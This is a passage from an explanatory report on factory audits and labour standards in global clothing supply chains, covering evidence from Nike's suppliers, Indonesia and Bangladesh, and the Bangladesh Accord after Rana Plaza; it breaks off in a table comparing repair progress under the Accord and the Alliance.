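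Adopters in India, Thailand and Malaysia gained more than half a letter grade. Those in China, which had nearly half the factories in the study, made no detectable gain. Chinese adopters had often converted only a few of their production lines, and the official union gives workers little say in how a factory runs, which may have stopped managers from giving them real responsibility.

Nike chose which factories to invite and favoured large suppliers with which it had long relationships, so this was not an experiment. Adopters' grades had not been rising faster than other factories' in the two years before they switched, which makes it less likely that Nike picked factories that were already improving. A factory that starts measuring its output carefully may also keep tidier time records, and an auditor might reward it for those, so some of the gain could reflect better record-keeping rather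 than better working conditions.

Other researchers have found that lean production can hurt workers. Oxfam studied 20 companies' supply chains and concluded that buyers' demands for fast delivery at lower prices were encouraging exploitative employment, because many suppliers imitated flexible production without learning how to manage it. The two findings can both be true, because the suppliers that worried Oxfam were less prepared than Nike's. Nike's suppliers sent managers for eight weeks of training and then planned the change with Nike's staff.

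The same data allow a rough test of whether auditing improves grades. When Distelhorst and colleagues controlled for the number of audits at each factory, the estimated benefit of lean did not change, and the number of audits had no clear effect on grades. The estimate for audits is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up.

### Whether better factories win more orders

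The theory of private regulation depends on brands rewarding factories that comply, or at least punishing those that don't. Distelhorst and Locke, in *Does Compliance Pay?*, examined whether this happens, using the records of a sourcing agent, a company that finds and audits factories for retailers. The main analysis covered 2,447 factories in 36 countries between 2009 and 2012.

In 2012, compliant factories received orders averaging $4.1 million, against $2.5 million for the others. But they were also bigger, delivered on time more often and made better products. The researchers therefore looked at how a factory's orders changed when its compliance status changed. A factory that became compliant gained about 4% in annual orders, or roughly $110,000, with a plausible range of 1% to 7%.

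The gain was clear only for clothing factories, and those making toys, cookware or furniture showed no reliable effect. Distelhorst and Locke suggest that activist pressure made clothing buyers care, since campaigners had concentrated on clothing. This is plausible, but clothing buyers differ from furniture buyers in other ways, including how easily they can move an order.

The agent's records don't show whether buyers ordered more goods or paid more for each one, and a 4% increase is worth far more to a factory if they paid more. Suppose a factory sells $1 million of clothing at a 2% profit margin, and so earns $20,000. If compliance brings 4% more orders at the same price, the factory earns an extra $800, which would cover few safety improvements such as fire doors. If it brings a 4% higher price on the same orders, profit triples to $60,000, before the cost of complying.

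The reward evidently wasn't enough to get most factories to comply. In 2012, 79% of the agent's suppliers were noncompliant, and those suppliers still had an average of $2.5 million each in orders. This is close to what the theory predicts when brands rarely carry out their threats, although factories that fell out of compliance did lose some business relative to those that stayed compliant.

Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) matched audits with purchase orders at a single clothing and equipment retailer that had a strong reputation for dealing with labour problems. The retailer persuaded some factories to improve and dropped others with poor records. But factories that improved did not receive more orders, and those that got worse tended, if anything, to receive more. The extra orders may have caused the worse audit results, since a factory with a sudden rush of orders will probably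 use more overtime and fail its next audit. Even so, the retailer's suppliers had good reason to avoid the worst audit results but little reason to improve beyond that.

### Factories that passed before a disaster

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a non-profit organization's standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some workers. RINA, the Italian firm that issued the certificate, had left the inspection to a local contractor.

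In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of setting the fire deliberately. But locked exits kept so many people from getting out, and checking exits is one of an auditor's simplest tasks.

Auditors had also visited factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh before it collapsed in April 2013. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had audited one of them, Phantom Apparels, under a European business association's code. The French company Bureau Veritas had audited another, New Wave, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Neither company's audits led anyone to close the building.

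The auditors replied that they had inspected working conditions, not the building's structure, and the business association said that it relied on local authorities to approve buildings. This is a fair description of what the brands had ordered. A social auditor with a checklist and time records can't tell whether a pillar will carry another floor of sewing machines and generators. But that means a clean audit gave the brand no information about the hazard that killed the most people, and the brand could have paid an engineer to look. Campaigners also complained that TÜV Rheinland's report had described the quality of the building's construction as good, which the company should not have judged if structure was outside its brief.

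The victims' legal claims have mostly failed:

- Survivors and relatives of those who died at Rana Plaza sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario. The court dismissed the case in 2017 and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2018. The judges applied Bangladeshi law, under which most of the claims were too late, and found that neither company had owed the workers a duty of care.
- A complaint against TÜV Rheinland went to a German government office that mediates disputes under international guidelines for business. The mediation ended in 2018 without an agreement.
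- Four Pakistanis sued KiK, a German discount retailer that was Ali Enterprises' main customer. A court in Dortmund dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed. KiK had separately agreed in 2016 to pay just over $5 million in compensation.
- RINA took part in mediation in Italy over the Karachi fire but declined to sign the resulting agreement in 2020.

AsiaGlobal Online observes that auditors and the brands that hire them seldom face legal consequences for inaccurate results. An auditing firm that doesn't expect to compensate victims has less reason to spend an extra day looking for locked doors. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* goes further and argues from three case studies that audit firms are complicit in abuses. Three cases chosen for their failures can't show how most audits turn out, and neither can the disasters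 in Karachi and at Rana Plaza. Audits may also have prevented fires, and those successes would go unreported.

### What audits miss

To measure what audits prevent, a researcher would need to compare audited factories with similar ones that nobody audited. None of these studies could do this, because auditing firms' records cover only the factories their auditors have visited. Unaudited factories are also getting hard to find in the export trade. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, private auditors are now more likely than government inspectors to visit clothing and electronics factories in countries from Vietnam to Honduras.

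Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, partly avoid this problem by using records from more than 1,000 suppliers of the clothing company Gap. They compare factories that scored just above and just below the line between two ratings, which should otherwise be alike in most respects. This comparison can isolate the effect of a bad rating on a factory, but not the effect of auditing, because auditors had visited the factories on both sides of the line.

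Audits may have helped Nike's factories even though their grades did not improve. Rising orders, shorter deadlines and falling prices were all putting pressure on factories at the time, and without an unaudited group for comparison, we can't tell whether conditions would have deteriorated further if nobody had been checking. For the same reason, improving audit scores at other brands are weak evidence that audits work, since conditions in those factories might have improved anyway as the country grew richer.

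Defenders of auditing argue that it should be judged on what auditors can see. An auditor can count toilets, test the emergency lights and notice boxes stacked against a door. There is some evidence that auditors do report such problems. In the records behind the study of lean production, Nike's auditors gave failing grades in 57% of health and safety audits, compared with 41% of labour audits.

Violations of union rights are harder for auditors to detect, because a private threat leaves no trace and workers may be afraid to mention it in an interview their employer arranged. Distelhorst and Locke call audits "poorly suited" to freedom of association. Short and colleagues left the subject out of their count because auditors interpreted the rules differently from country to country. According to Riles, Kuruvilla also found that brands' audits fail to look for violations of the right to organize.

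Difficulty of detection is only part of the explanation. Anner (2012) argues in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* that programmes under corporate influence concentrate on wages, hours and safety because companies gain legitimacy from detecting those violations. Inspectors can find interference with unions when they look for it, as the Fair Labor Association did at Foxconn and the Worker Rights Consortium did at Russell Athletic's plants in Honduras. Both investigations took far longer than an ordinary audit, which lasts a day or two.

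The defence also fits Karachi poorly, because auditors are supposed to be good at spotting locked exits and barred windows. A careful inspector should have seen the bars but could have missed the locks, because a manager who knows when the auditor is coming can unlock the doors that morning and lock them again in the afternoon.

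## Measured effects on wages, jobs, safety and sales

Brands' inspection records lack comparisons with factories that no brand inspects. Economists have instead used government censuses and surveys, which cover both kinds of factory, and one ran an experiment that randomly assigned factories to a programme. They mostly found that pay or conditions improved, a more favourable result than the inspection records give. But the estimates depend heavily on which workers or factories serve as the comparison.

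### Indonesia, 1990 to 1996

In *Improving the conditions of workers?*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) used difference-in-differences, the same method as the lean-manufacturing study, to compare changes in pay at Indonesian factories that campaigners targeted with changes at other Indonesian factories. This comparison isolates the campaigns' effect only if pay in both groups would have changed in the same way without them. They started from the average yearly pay of production workers, in 1996 dollars.

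| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of textiles, clothing and shoes | $623 | $886 | $263 |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | $81 |
| Domestic plants making textiles, clothing and shoes | $459 | $613 | $154 |
| Domestic plants in other industries | $483 | $661 | $178 |

Exporters in the industries that campaigners criticized raised pay by $182 more than other exporters did. Domestic plants in the same industries, which campaigners could not pressure through a foreign brand, raised pay by slightly less than other domestic plants.

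Part of the $182 came from Indonesia's minimum wage, which rose by almost 150% in dollar terms over these years, rather than from the campaigns. Exporters of clothes and shoes had started from lower pay than other exporters, so they had to raise wages further to comply with the minimum.

To separate the two causes, Harrison and Scorse made a second comparison within the textile, clothing and shoe industries. They identified the districts where contractors for brands such as Nike, Reebok and Adidas operated and where the press and campaigners had focused. They counted a plant as targeted if it was in one of those districts and either exported or had foreign owners. Real wages rose 20 to 25% more at targeted plants than at other exporting or foreign-owned plants in the same industries, although the minimum wage had risen for both groups.

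The estimate is probably too low for factories that supplied Nike, because a plant could count as targeted without making anything for Nike. Skilled workers' pay at the targeted plants did not rise faster than elsewhere. A local boom would probably have raised their pay too, so a boom is a less likely explanation for unskilled workers' gains.

Harrison and Scorse's estimate of the wage effect changed between versions of their study. In the 2004 working paper, they put it at 10 to 20% relative to exporters and foreign-owned plants in other industries. In the 2010 article, they compared both regions and industries, and described the resulting wage gains as large. In 2004, they wrote that targeted plants were more likely to close, but that hiring at the surviving plants made up for the lost jobs. In 2010, they linked the higher risk of closure to smaller plants and reported that investment and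 profits fell, but still found no significant effect on employment. The fall in profits suggests that owners paid for much of the wage increase.

The minimum wage rose because of a different kind of American pressure. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking their government to withdraw Indonesia's trade preferences, which by 1996 lowered tariffs on nearly a quarter of Indonesia's exports to the United States. The petitions concerned rights such as organizing and striking, not wages. Indonesia's government eased some restrictions on unions but mostly responded by raising the minimum wage, which also helped calm strikers who were demanding the legal minimum.

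Harrison and Scorse estimate that the higher minimum wage raised real wages by about 25% across manufacturing. It also seems to have reduced unskilled employment, by as much as 10 percentage points according to the 2004 paper, whereas the campaigns did not. This is possibly because the minimum wage also applied to small domestic firms with thin profits, while the campaigns mostly affected exporters, which could better afford higher wages. Together, the minimum wage and the campaigns raised unskilled workers' real pay at targeted plants by as much as half.

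Many firms ignored the higher minimum wage. In 1995, fewer than 40% of domestically owned firms paid their production workers an average wage above it, compared with 70% of foreign-owned firms. After controlling for differences such as plant size, Harrison and Scorse still found higher compliance among foreign-owned firms and, to a smaller degree, among exporters, as they had predicted from the compliance inequality.

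Timing is the weakest part of the case that the campaigns raised wages. Newspapers published almost nothing on Indonesian sweatshops in 1990, and their coverage peaked in 1996, the last year of the data. Much of the wage growth therefore came before most American shoppers had heard of the problem. Strikes had more than tripled by 1992 and may have been most common in the same export districts. If so, they could have raised pay there without help from foreign campaigners. But foreign attention may have helped the strikers, since the Indonesian government was reluctant to crack down on them while Washington was reviewing Indonesia's trade status.

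Harrison and Scorse stopped at 1996 because the currency crisis of 1997 made it almost impossible to isolate other effects. A brand that took several years to move its orders to Vietnam would not show up in their data, so their finding on jobs is evidence against the economists' warning about relocation only for the short run. The finding still led the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford to rethink his assumptions about anti-sweatshop campaigns, according to Middlebury's *MIIS Professor’s Article Convinces Financial Times Columnist to Rethink Economics of Sweatshops*.

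### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

After Rana Plaza collapsed in Bangladesh in April 2013, foreign brands set up two factory-safety programmes, the Accord and the Alliance, and became more reluctant to buy from factories that passed work to smaller ones. The government also raised the garment industry's minimum wage. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) estimates the combined effect of these changes on garment workers, using six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey carried out between 2003 and 2016. Its interviewers question people in their households, so the answers do not pass through a factory manager or a brand's auditor.

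Their method adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. They first measured how garment workers' pay and conditions changed relative to other workers' in the four districts that supply most of Bangladesh's clothing exports: Dhaka, Gazipur, Narayanganj and Chittagong. They then subtracted the same relative change in the rest of the country, where foreign brands bought much less. This removes the effects of anything that happened to garment workers nationwide or to all workers in the export districts.

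Wages rose by about 10%, and working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a worker from an average job to one with better conditions than about 79% of the others.

The measure of working conditions combines sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, work-related injuries and illness, dangerous surroundings, and harassment, according to *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* (Nagashima 2024), a summary for a Japanese research institute. It does not include whether the building is structurally sound, so a worker's score could rise substantially because her factory had started granting sick leave, even if its pillars were as weak as before.

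Pay and conditions improved together in Bangladesh, although in a competitive labour market a job that becomes safer should pay less, because employers no longer have to compensate workers for the danger. Nagashima's explanation is that a few large employers may have been holding wages below the competitive level, which left them room to improve both. The higher minimum wage must also have helped. Workers who invoked Rana Plaza in their protests had demanded 9,500 taka a month and got 5,300. But the old minimum of 3,000 taka was three years old, so the government might have raised it anyway, and some of the 10% rise in pay may not have resulted from foreign scrutiny.

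In an earlier draft of the same study, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) reached a much more negative conclusion about women's pay. They compared garment workers with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other industries chosen because their earlier trends were similar. For women, two industries, food and drink and mineral products, made up well over half of the blend. Women's wages in the garment industry rose by about 20% relative to the blend in late 2013, but by 2016 they were about 20% below where they would otherwise have been. Women were also working about three hours a week longer and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract.

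The published design has the advantage that a nationwide pay rise for women in, say, food factories would no longer look like a pay cut for garment workers. The draft's main comparison group also failed a test, because women's wages in those industries had not moved in parallel with garment wages before the collapse. However, a second group, matched on wages alone, passed the test and gave much the same result. The 10% rise is therefore less certain than the improvement in conditions, which appears in both versions, at 0.45 standard deviations in the draft and 0.80 in the article.

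The main threat to the published estimate is that another event might have affected only export garment workers at about the same time. Bossavie and colleagues checked other countries' clothing exports for signs of such an event and thought it unlikely. Workers may also have moved between districts or industries in response to the reforms, which would make the comparison less reliable in the later years.

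The effect on jobs is disputed. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023), which also uses a synthetic control, estimates that the activism after the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017, than it would otherwise have had. But survey data in the 2020 draft show only a brief dip in garment employment, which had passed by 2015. Bangladesh's share of world clothing exports also kept growing, from 4.2% in 2010 to 6.4% in 2018.

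These findings conflict less than they seem to. If an industry stays at 4 million jobs while its comparison group grows by nearly 9% a year, it will be about 28% behind after four years without having dismissed anyone. Garment employment in Bangladesh had grown by an average of 15.5% a year since the early 1980s, so a forecast based on past growth would have been high. The main question is whether the industry would have kept growing that fast, which no industry does indefinitely. The loss of factories is more plausible, because the number registered with the exporters' association fell noticeably after the collapse. Many of those that closed may have been small subcontractors, which industry experts believe had the worst conditions.

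### An experiment with safety committees

In July 2013 Bangladesh amended its labour law to require a safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers. Workers and managers hold equal numbers of seats, and the committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted the rule because they saw it as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the details and did little to enforce them.

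The Alliance, a group of 29 mostly North American clothing companies and retailers, decided to enforce the law among its suppliers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, randomised which of 84 factories, with nearly 92,000 workers in total, would go first. In 2017 and 2018 the Alliance set out to enforce the law at 41 of them. The other 43 were the comparison group and joined the programme after the study. Because the Alliance always introduced its programmes in stages, the factories didn't know which group they were in.

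At each factory where the programme went ahead, two workers and two managers received two days of training. The committee then wrote a plan and had to email proof of each activity, such as a risk assessment, within two or three days of completing it. The Alliance checked this evidence for six months with phone calls and visits. A factory that repeatedly sent nothing risked suspension, which meant losing the orders of all 29 companies. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories in its five and a half years. By acting together, the companies also prevented the free-riding that weakens a single brand's threats.

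Boudreau's team spent a day at each factory before the programme began, and again about five and ten months later. By the second visit, compliance with the committee law had risen by 0.22 standard deviations relative to the comparison factories. The committees met more often, and 56% had carried out a risk assessment, against 15% in the comparison group.

Even so, the committees at 13 of the 36 treated factories that had joined the programme by the second visit had still not assessed any risks, although the Alliance's records showed that they had. A couple of these factories had forged the record. A brand that relied on its own files would have overestimated the effect of its programme, much as audit records overstate compliance.

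Safety improved by about 0.16 standard deviations on an index that combined an independent inspector's checklist, progress on building repairs, workers' knowledge of safety, and how aware workers and senior managers were of the committee. Most of the improvement came from the checklist. Workers were more likely to be using machines with guards and wearing the right protective equipment. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15% fewer workers visited the clinic on an average day. Officially recorded injuries rose by a quarter, though that could be chance. The increase came entirely from minor injuries, which suggests that workers had become more willing to report them. Accident counts alone may therefore be a poor measure of a safety programme.

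Building repairs did not speed up. Some factories had already finished most of theirs, and the remaining repairs were often expensive. Nobody died at work in the 84 factories during the study, so the experiment can't show whether safety committees prevent deaths.

Boudreau found no significant change in wages or employment, each of which was an estimated 1% or so below the comparison group. Excluding a comparison factory that partly shut down, the best estimates are productivity gains of 4 to 6%, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 3%. The 53 factories that exported directly did not raise their prices.

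Only half the factories gained much. Boudreau divided them by how often their managers held meetings with workers about production, a rough sign of how well a factory is run. The effects at the second visit, in standard deviations, were very different:

| Measure | Better-managed factories | Worse-managed factories |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Safety | +0.23 | +0.06 |
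| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.03 | −0.27 |

The gap in compliance is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in safety could be. Boudreau suggests that workers at the badly run factories may have become less satisfied because they learned through the committee that their employer would not listen. By the third visit, their satisfaction had recovered to the comparison group's level, and satisfaction at the better-managed factories had risen above that level.

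The improvement in compliance lasted at least three or four months after the intensive checks ended. The safety advantage shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, partly because the comparison factories were also improving, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

Because factories were assigned at random, these results avoid most of the doubts about the Indonesian findings, but the sample is small and unusual. Factories could join only after holding proper elections for workers' representatives, which often took months to arrange, and all 84 were already subject to the Alliance's building inspections. The experiment therefore measures what intensive enforcement adds at factories that brands were already supervising. Factories that no foreign buyer has visited might respond more strongly, or might be too badly run to respond at all.

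Boudreau found no evidence that the training or the written plan explained the gains. That leaves the monitoring and the threat of suspension, whose effects the experiment can't separate. According to Boudreau's summary of Amengual and Distelhorst's study of Gap's suppliers, a failing audit grade led factories to improve if it came with a threat of reduced orders.

### Where the factory studies agree

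| Study | Comparison | Wages | Jobs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and Scorse | Targeted plants with other plants in Indonesia | Large rise | No significant effect | – |
| Bossavie and colleagues | Export garment workers with other workers and districts in Bangladesh | Up about 10% | – | Up 0.80 standard deviations |
| Grier and colleagues | Bangladesh's garment industry with a synthetic control | – | 28.3% fewer than expected by 2017 | – |
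| Boudreau | 84 Bangladeshi factories assigned by chance | No significant effect | No significant effect | Safety up 0.16 standard deviations, then fading |

None of the published studies found that outside pressure lowered wages, and both studies that measured conditions found an improvement. Their figures for conditions are not directly comparable, because one index covers things like leave, contracts and abuse, while the other covers things like machine guards, building repairs and knowledge of safety. The pressure was also far greater in one case, where it included a disaster, a minimum-wage rise and two inspection programmes, than in the other, where brands enforced a single rule for six months. It makes sense that the narrower intervention had a smaller effect, though the size of that effect is the best established of the four.

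Pressure seems to have been hardest on weak factories. In Indonesia smaller plants were more likely to close, in Bangladesh the number of registered factories fell, and in the experiment the badly managed factories gained almost nothing. Average effects may therefore hide job losses among a minority of workers, while most got better jobs. Boudreau cites a model with a similar result, fitted to data on multinationals in Costa Rica. In it, the companies' enforcement of standards reduced their suppliers' sales and employment but raised the earnings of the suppliers' workers and left the country as a whole better off.

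### Sales and share prices

Brands had less reason to respond to campaigns that customers and investors ignored. Tim Bartley and Curtis Child, the sociologists who found that campaigners singled out large and well-regarded companies, also examined how the targets' business fared. Campaigns were associated with weaker share prices and, at some kinds of company, lower sales.

This evidence is hard to interpret because the targeted companies already differed from other clothing companies. A famous brand can lose sales because fashions change, and its fame also attracts protesters. Tracking each company over time controls for its permanent advantages, but not for a slump that coincides with a campaign. For example, the fall in Nike's share price before Knight's 1998 speech coincided with both protests and the Asian financial crisis.

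Experiments in shops avoid this problem, since the researcher decides which products carry a label. At ABC Carpet & Home, an upmarket furnishings store in Manhattan, Michael Hiscox and Nicholas Smyth labelled some towels and candles as made in factories with fair labour conditions. Sales of the labelled goods rose relative to similar unlabelled ones, and rose again when the store increased the labelled goods' prices by 10 to 20%.

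Demand doesn't usually rise with price. Perhaps the higher price made the label more believable, or shoppers took the price as a sign of quality. But the result comes from a single store with well-off customers. Labelling one pile of towels may also have made the unlabelled pile beside it look suspect, and a brand that labelled its whole range would lose that contrast.

Jens Hainmueller and Hiscox later ran a larger test in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores across the United States. Labels describing the company's efforts to improve factory conditions raised sales of a relatively expensive women's item by about 14%, but made no clear difference to sales of cheaper items. Outlet shoppers are looking for bargains, so they may care less than average about labels. But the lack of a clear effect on cheaper items still matters, because price pressure on factories is strongest for cheap clothes.

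Both shop experiments found that some customers will reward better conditions when they see a label. Neither measured the effect of a campaign, which tells shoppers that a brand is bad and reaches many of them through the news rather than in a shop. Customers who ignore a reassuring label on a cheap shirt might still avoid the shirt after reading that a 13-year-old sewed it. Bartley and Child's evidence is closer to that situation but comes from a weaker study design.

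Even a modest or uncertain loss of sales can persuade a brand to change, since the changes that campaigners asked for were often cheap. Factory labour was a tiny part of the retail price for a company like Nike, so the company could rationally agree to a small increase in factory pay to avoid even a small risk of losing customers.

### Other countries and decades

The large wage gains in Indonesia came from an unusual combination of conditions. Pay at the targeted plants started very low, the legal minimum was rising quickly, workers were striking, and the American government was threatening to withdraw the country's trade preferences. Campaigners could also focus on a few very famous brands. Where the legal minimum is not rising and the police break up strikes, a foreign campaign would probably achieve less.

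Bangladesh after 2013 was exceptional too. More than 1,100 people had died in one building collapse, and most of the industry's large foreign buyers joined one of two programmes within months. Campaigners elsewhere can't count on as much attention or coordination. Bangladesh also exported little besides clothing, so its government could hardly ignore the buyers.

Boudreau's experiment depends less on such circumstances, because both groups of factories went through the same events. Its result probably applies best where a few buyers can jointly threaten a factory's orders and where the factory's obligations are already set by law. The finding about management is likely to apply elsewhere too, since every exporting country has badly run factories, and a brand that only threatens them can't count on any improvement.

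## The Bangladesh Accord after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page. Huge cracks had appeared in the building beforehand. The garment workers and others who worked there left, but the garment workers had to go back in, as Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander recount on a London School of Economics blog. Social auditors had visited some of the factories without examining the structure.

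Three weeks after the collapse, H&M, Tesco and other large brands signed a contract that let unions take them to arbitration over the safety of buildings the brands did not own. Most brands had refused such terms before.

### A text that was ready in advance

Campaigners probably could not have negotiated a contract like this in three weeks without earlier talks to build on. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour-rights groups, describes talks with Gap in 2011 over a safety memorandum and says Gap contributed some of the final wording. Parallel talks with PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, began in late 2011. In October 2012 Gap announced that it would run its own programme instead, with no role for unions and no binding commitments.

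Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013), posted two days after the collapse, describes what the memorandum would have cost a brand. The brand would pay a share of the inspection costs based on its size, up to $500,000 a year, and would fund repairs by paying factories higher prices. Labour groups thought that factories needed price rises of about 3% a year, or 15 cents on a garment that a brand buys for $5. Disputes would go to binding arbitration. The costs were small for a large retailer, so the brands that refused were probably more worried about arbitration than about money.

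Brands and unions signed the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh on 15 May 2013, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013), published the same day, listed H&M, Marks & Spencer, Tesco, Sainsbury's, Benetton and Calvin Klein among the participating companies. More than 200 companies from over 20 countries eventually joined.

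James, Miles and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, attribute the brands' change of mind to the horror of the disaster and the public pressure that followed. Earlier deaths had not been enough to change it, although fires and collapses had killed roughly 800 Bangladeshi garment workers in the eight years before Rana Plaza, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*. Signing together must also have helped, because each brand could see its competitors taking on the same costs.

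Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord. Common Dreams (2013) reported that at the end of May campaigners still hoped public pressure would make them sign, and feared that the whole system would suffer if they didn't. That summer the two companies helped found the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme of mostly North American companies.

### What the brands agreed to

| Article | Duty of a brand that signed |
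|---|---|
| 5 | Accept the steering committee's decision in a dispute, or go to binding arbitration |
| 9 | Make its suppliers submit to safety inspections |
| 11 | Accept publication of the inspection reports |
| 12 | Make its suppliers carry out the repairs |
| 21 | Stop buying from suppliers that refuse |
| 22 | Agree prices and other terms that make safe buildings and repairs affordable for the factory |

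A steering committee of seven ran the scheme. The unions chose three members, the companies chose three, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair, so neither side had a majority. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government had seats only on an advisory board.

The Accord hired engineering firms for the initial inspections and used its own engineers for the return visits. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that the Accord had a budget of about $11 million a year and employed 94 engineers by 2018. The budget came to about $6,800 a year for each factory, which pays for far more than a social auditor's visit of a day or two.

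Brands also had to make suppliers respect workers' right to refuse unsafe work, including entering a building that looked dangerous. The workers at Rana Plaza had needed that right. The LSE researchers later interviewed 1,500 garment workers at home, and 90% of those in factories under the Accord or the Alliance said they could refuse to enter an unsafe building.

Article 5 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* gave unions a way to enforce the agreement against brands. A union first took its complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final. If the brand ignored that decision, the union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce it under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration awards.

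The relatives of Rana Plaza's victims who sued Loblaw had no contract like the Accord, and they lost. A union enforcing the Accord only had to show that the brand had broken its own promise.

Factory owners had not signed the Accord, so they could not use Article 5. An owner whose buyers paid too little to cover the repairs could complain, but only the unions could bring a case against the brand.

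### From a locked gate to a lost contract

Many Bangladeshi factories had folding metal gates across their exits, which managers could lock. When the Accord began, 97% of its factories had lockable or collapsible gates that made escape unsafe. It dealt with such a gate as follows:

1. An engineer finds the gate during the initial inspection and records it in a report.
2. The factory owner and the brands that buy there write a repair plan with a deadline for each fault. Work that takes hours or days, such as removing a gate, is due immediately, while complex repairs can take up to a year. The owner and the brand also sign a plan for paying.
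3. The Accord publishes the report and the plan on its website.
4. The owner reports that the gate has gone. The Accord lists the repair as "pending verification" until one of its engineers has returned to check. In 2016 its engineers visited each factory every three to four months.
5. If the gate is still there, the owner receives a series of warnings, in three stages.
6. If the owner still refuses, every brand in the Accord has to stop buying from the factory.

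By March 2018, 96.5% of the factories had fixed the problems with their gates. Other repairs were harder, and 823 factories still lacked fire detection and alarm systems that met the standard, while 286 had not properly carried out their plans to limit the weight on each floor. The Accord had expelled 96 factories and had 612 under warning, 111 of them at the last stage.

Expulsion was a much larger penalty than any single brand could impose, because the factory lost all its Accord buyers at once. But after those brands left, nobody remained to press for repairs, and the workers might stay in the same unsafe building.

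Giving three warnings would have taken too long when a building was at risk of collapse. Anner counts 50 factories that had to evacuate temporarily because the Accord's engineers found them too weak to occupy. Only a unanimous panel could overrule a recommendation to evacuate. The panel consisted of the government, the national engineering university, and one engineer each from the Accord and the Alliance.

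Workers could report hazards between inspections, anonymously if they preferred. In July 2017 a member of the safety committee at a factory called Unique Designers complained that they had lost their job for serving on it. The Accord's investigators agreed, and the factory had to take the worker back. By March 2018 the Accord had received more than 500 complaints, most in the previous year, and had resolved nearly 200.

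### The two arbitration cases

In 2016, IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations behind the Accord, used Article 5 to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor agreed terms that let suppliers afford the work, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The court required the brands' names to stay confidential.

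The arbitrators did not rule that they could hear the claims until 4 September 2017, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm. Alford had welcomed the Accord in 2013 but criticized the drafting of its arbitration clause, and the parties did spend about a year on whether the unions had met the conditions for using it. After that the brands gave in quickly:

- In December 2017 one brand settled and promised substantial support for repairs at its 200 Bangladeshi suppliers.
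- In January 2018 the other agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains, IndustriALL announced. It signed eight days after the unions filed their written reply.

The tribunal ended both cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the brands had met all the settlement terms by then.

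The $2 million comes to about $13,000 per factory. The Alliance estimated that a typical factory needed $250,000 to $350,000 of repairs, so the settlement would have covered around 5% of the cost if the factories had not begun repairs. Many had already finished much of the work by 2018, and the Accord gave the money only to factories that qualified.

Anner argues that the cases served as a warning to every other brand in the Accord. This is plausible, and an interviewee told James and colleagues that unions used the threat of a case to get brands to act. But nobody knows how many brands acted for that reason. Because the two brands settled, the arbitrators never ruled on whether either had broken the Accord, or on how much a brand must pay for repairs to count as affordable. Confidentiality also spared the two brands the bad publicity that campaigners had relied on since the 1990s.

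### Repairs under the Accord and the Alliance

Like the Accord, the Alliance sent independent inspectors, required repair plans and cut off factories that refused to cooperate. But unions could not take its members to arbitration, and it published less. Campaigners who wanted to check on Alliance suppliers had to use the Accord's data on the factories that both schemes covered.

Both started very slowly. They had finished inspecting the factories on their lists in 2014, and the Accord alone had found more than 80,000 faults. The table's figures for 2016 come from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza* (2016), those for 2017 from the same centre's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), and those for 2018 from Anner.

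| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories with every repair finished, April 2016 | 2 of 1,667 | 24 (3%) |
| Factories with every repair finished, spring 2017 | 7 | 72 |
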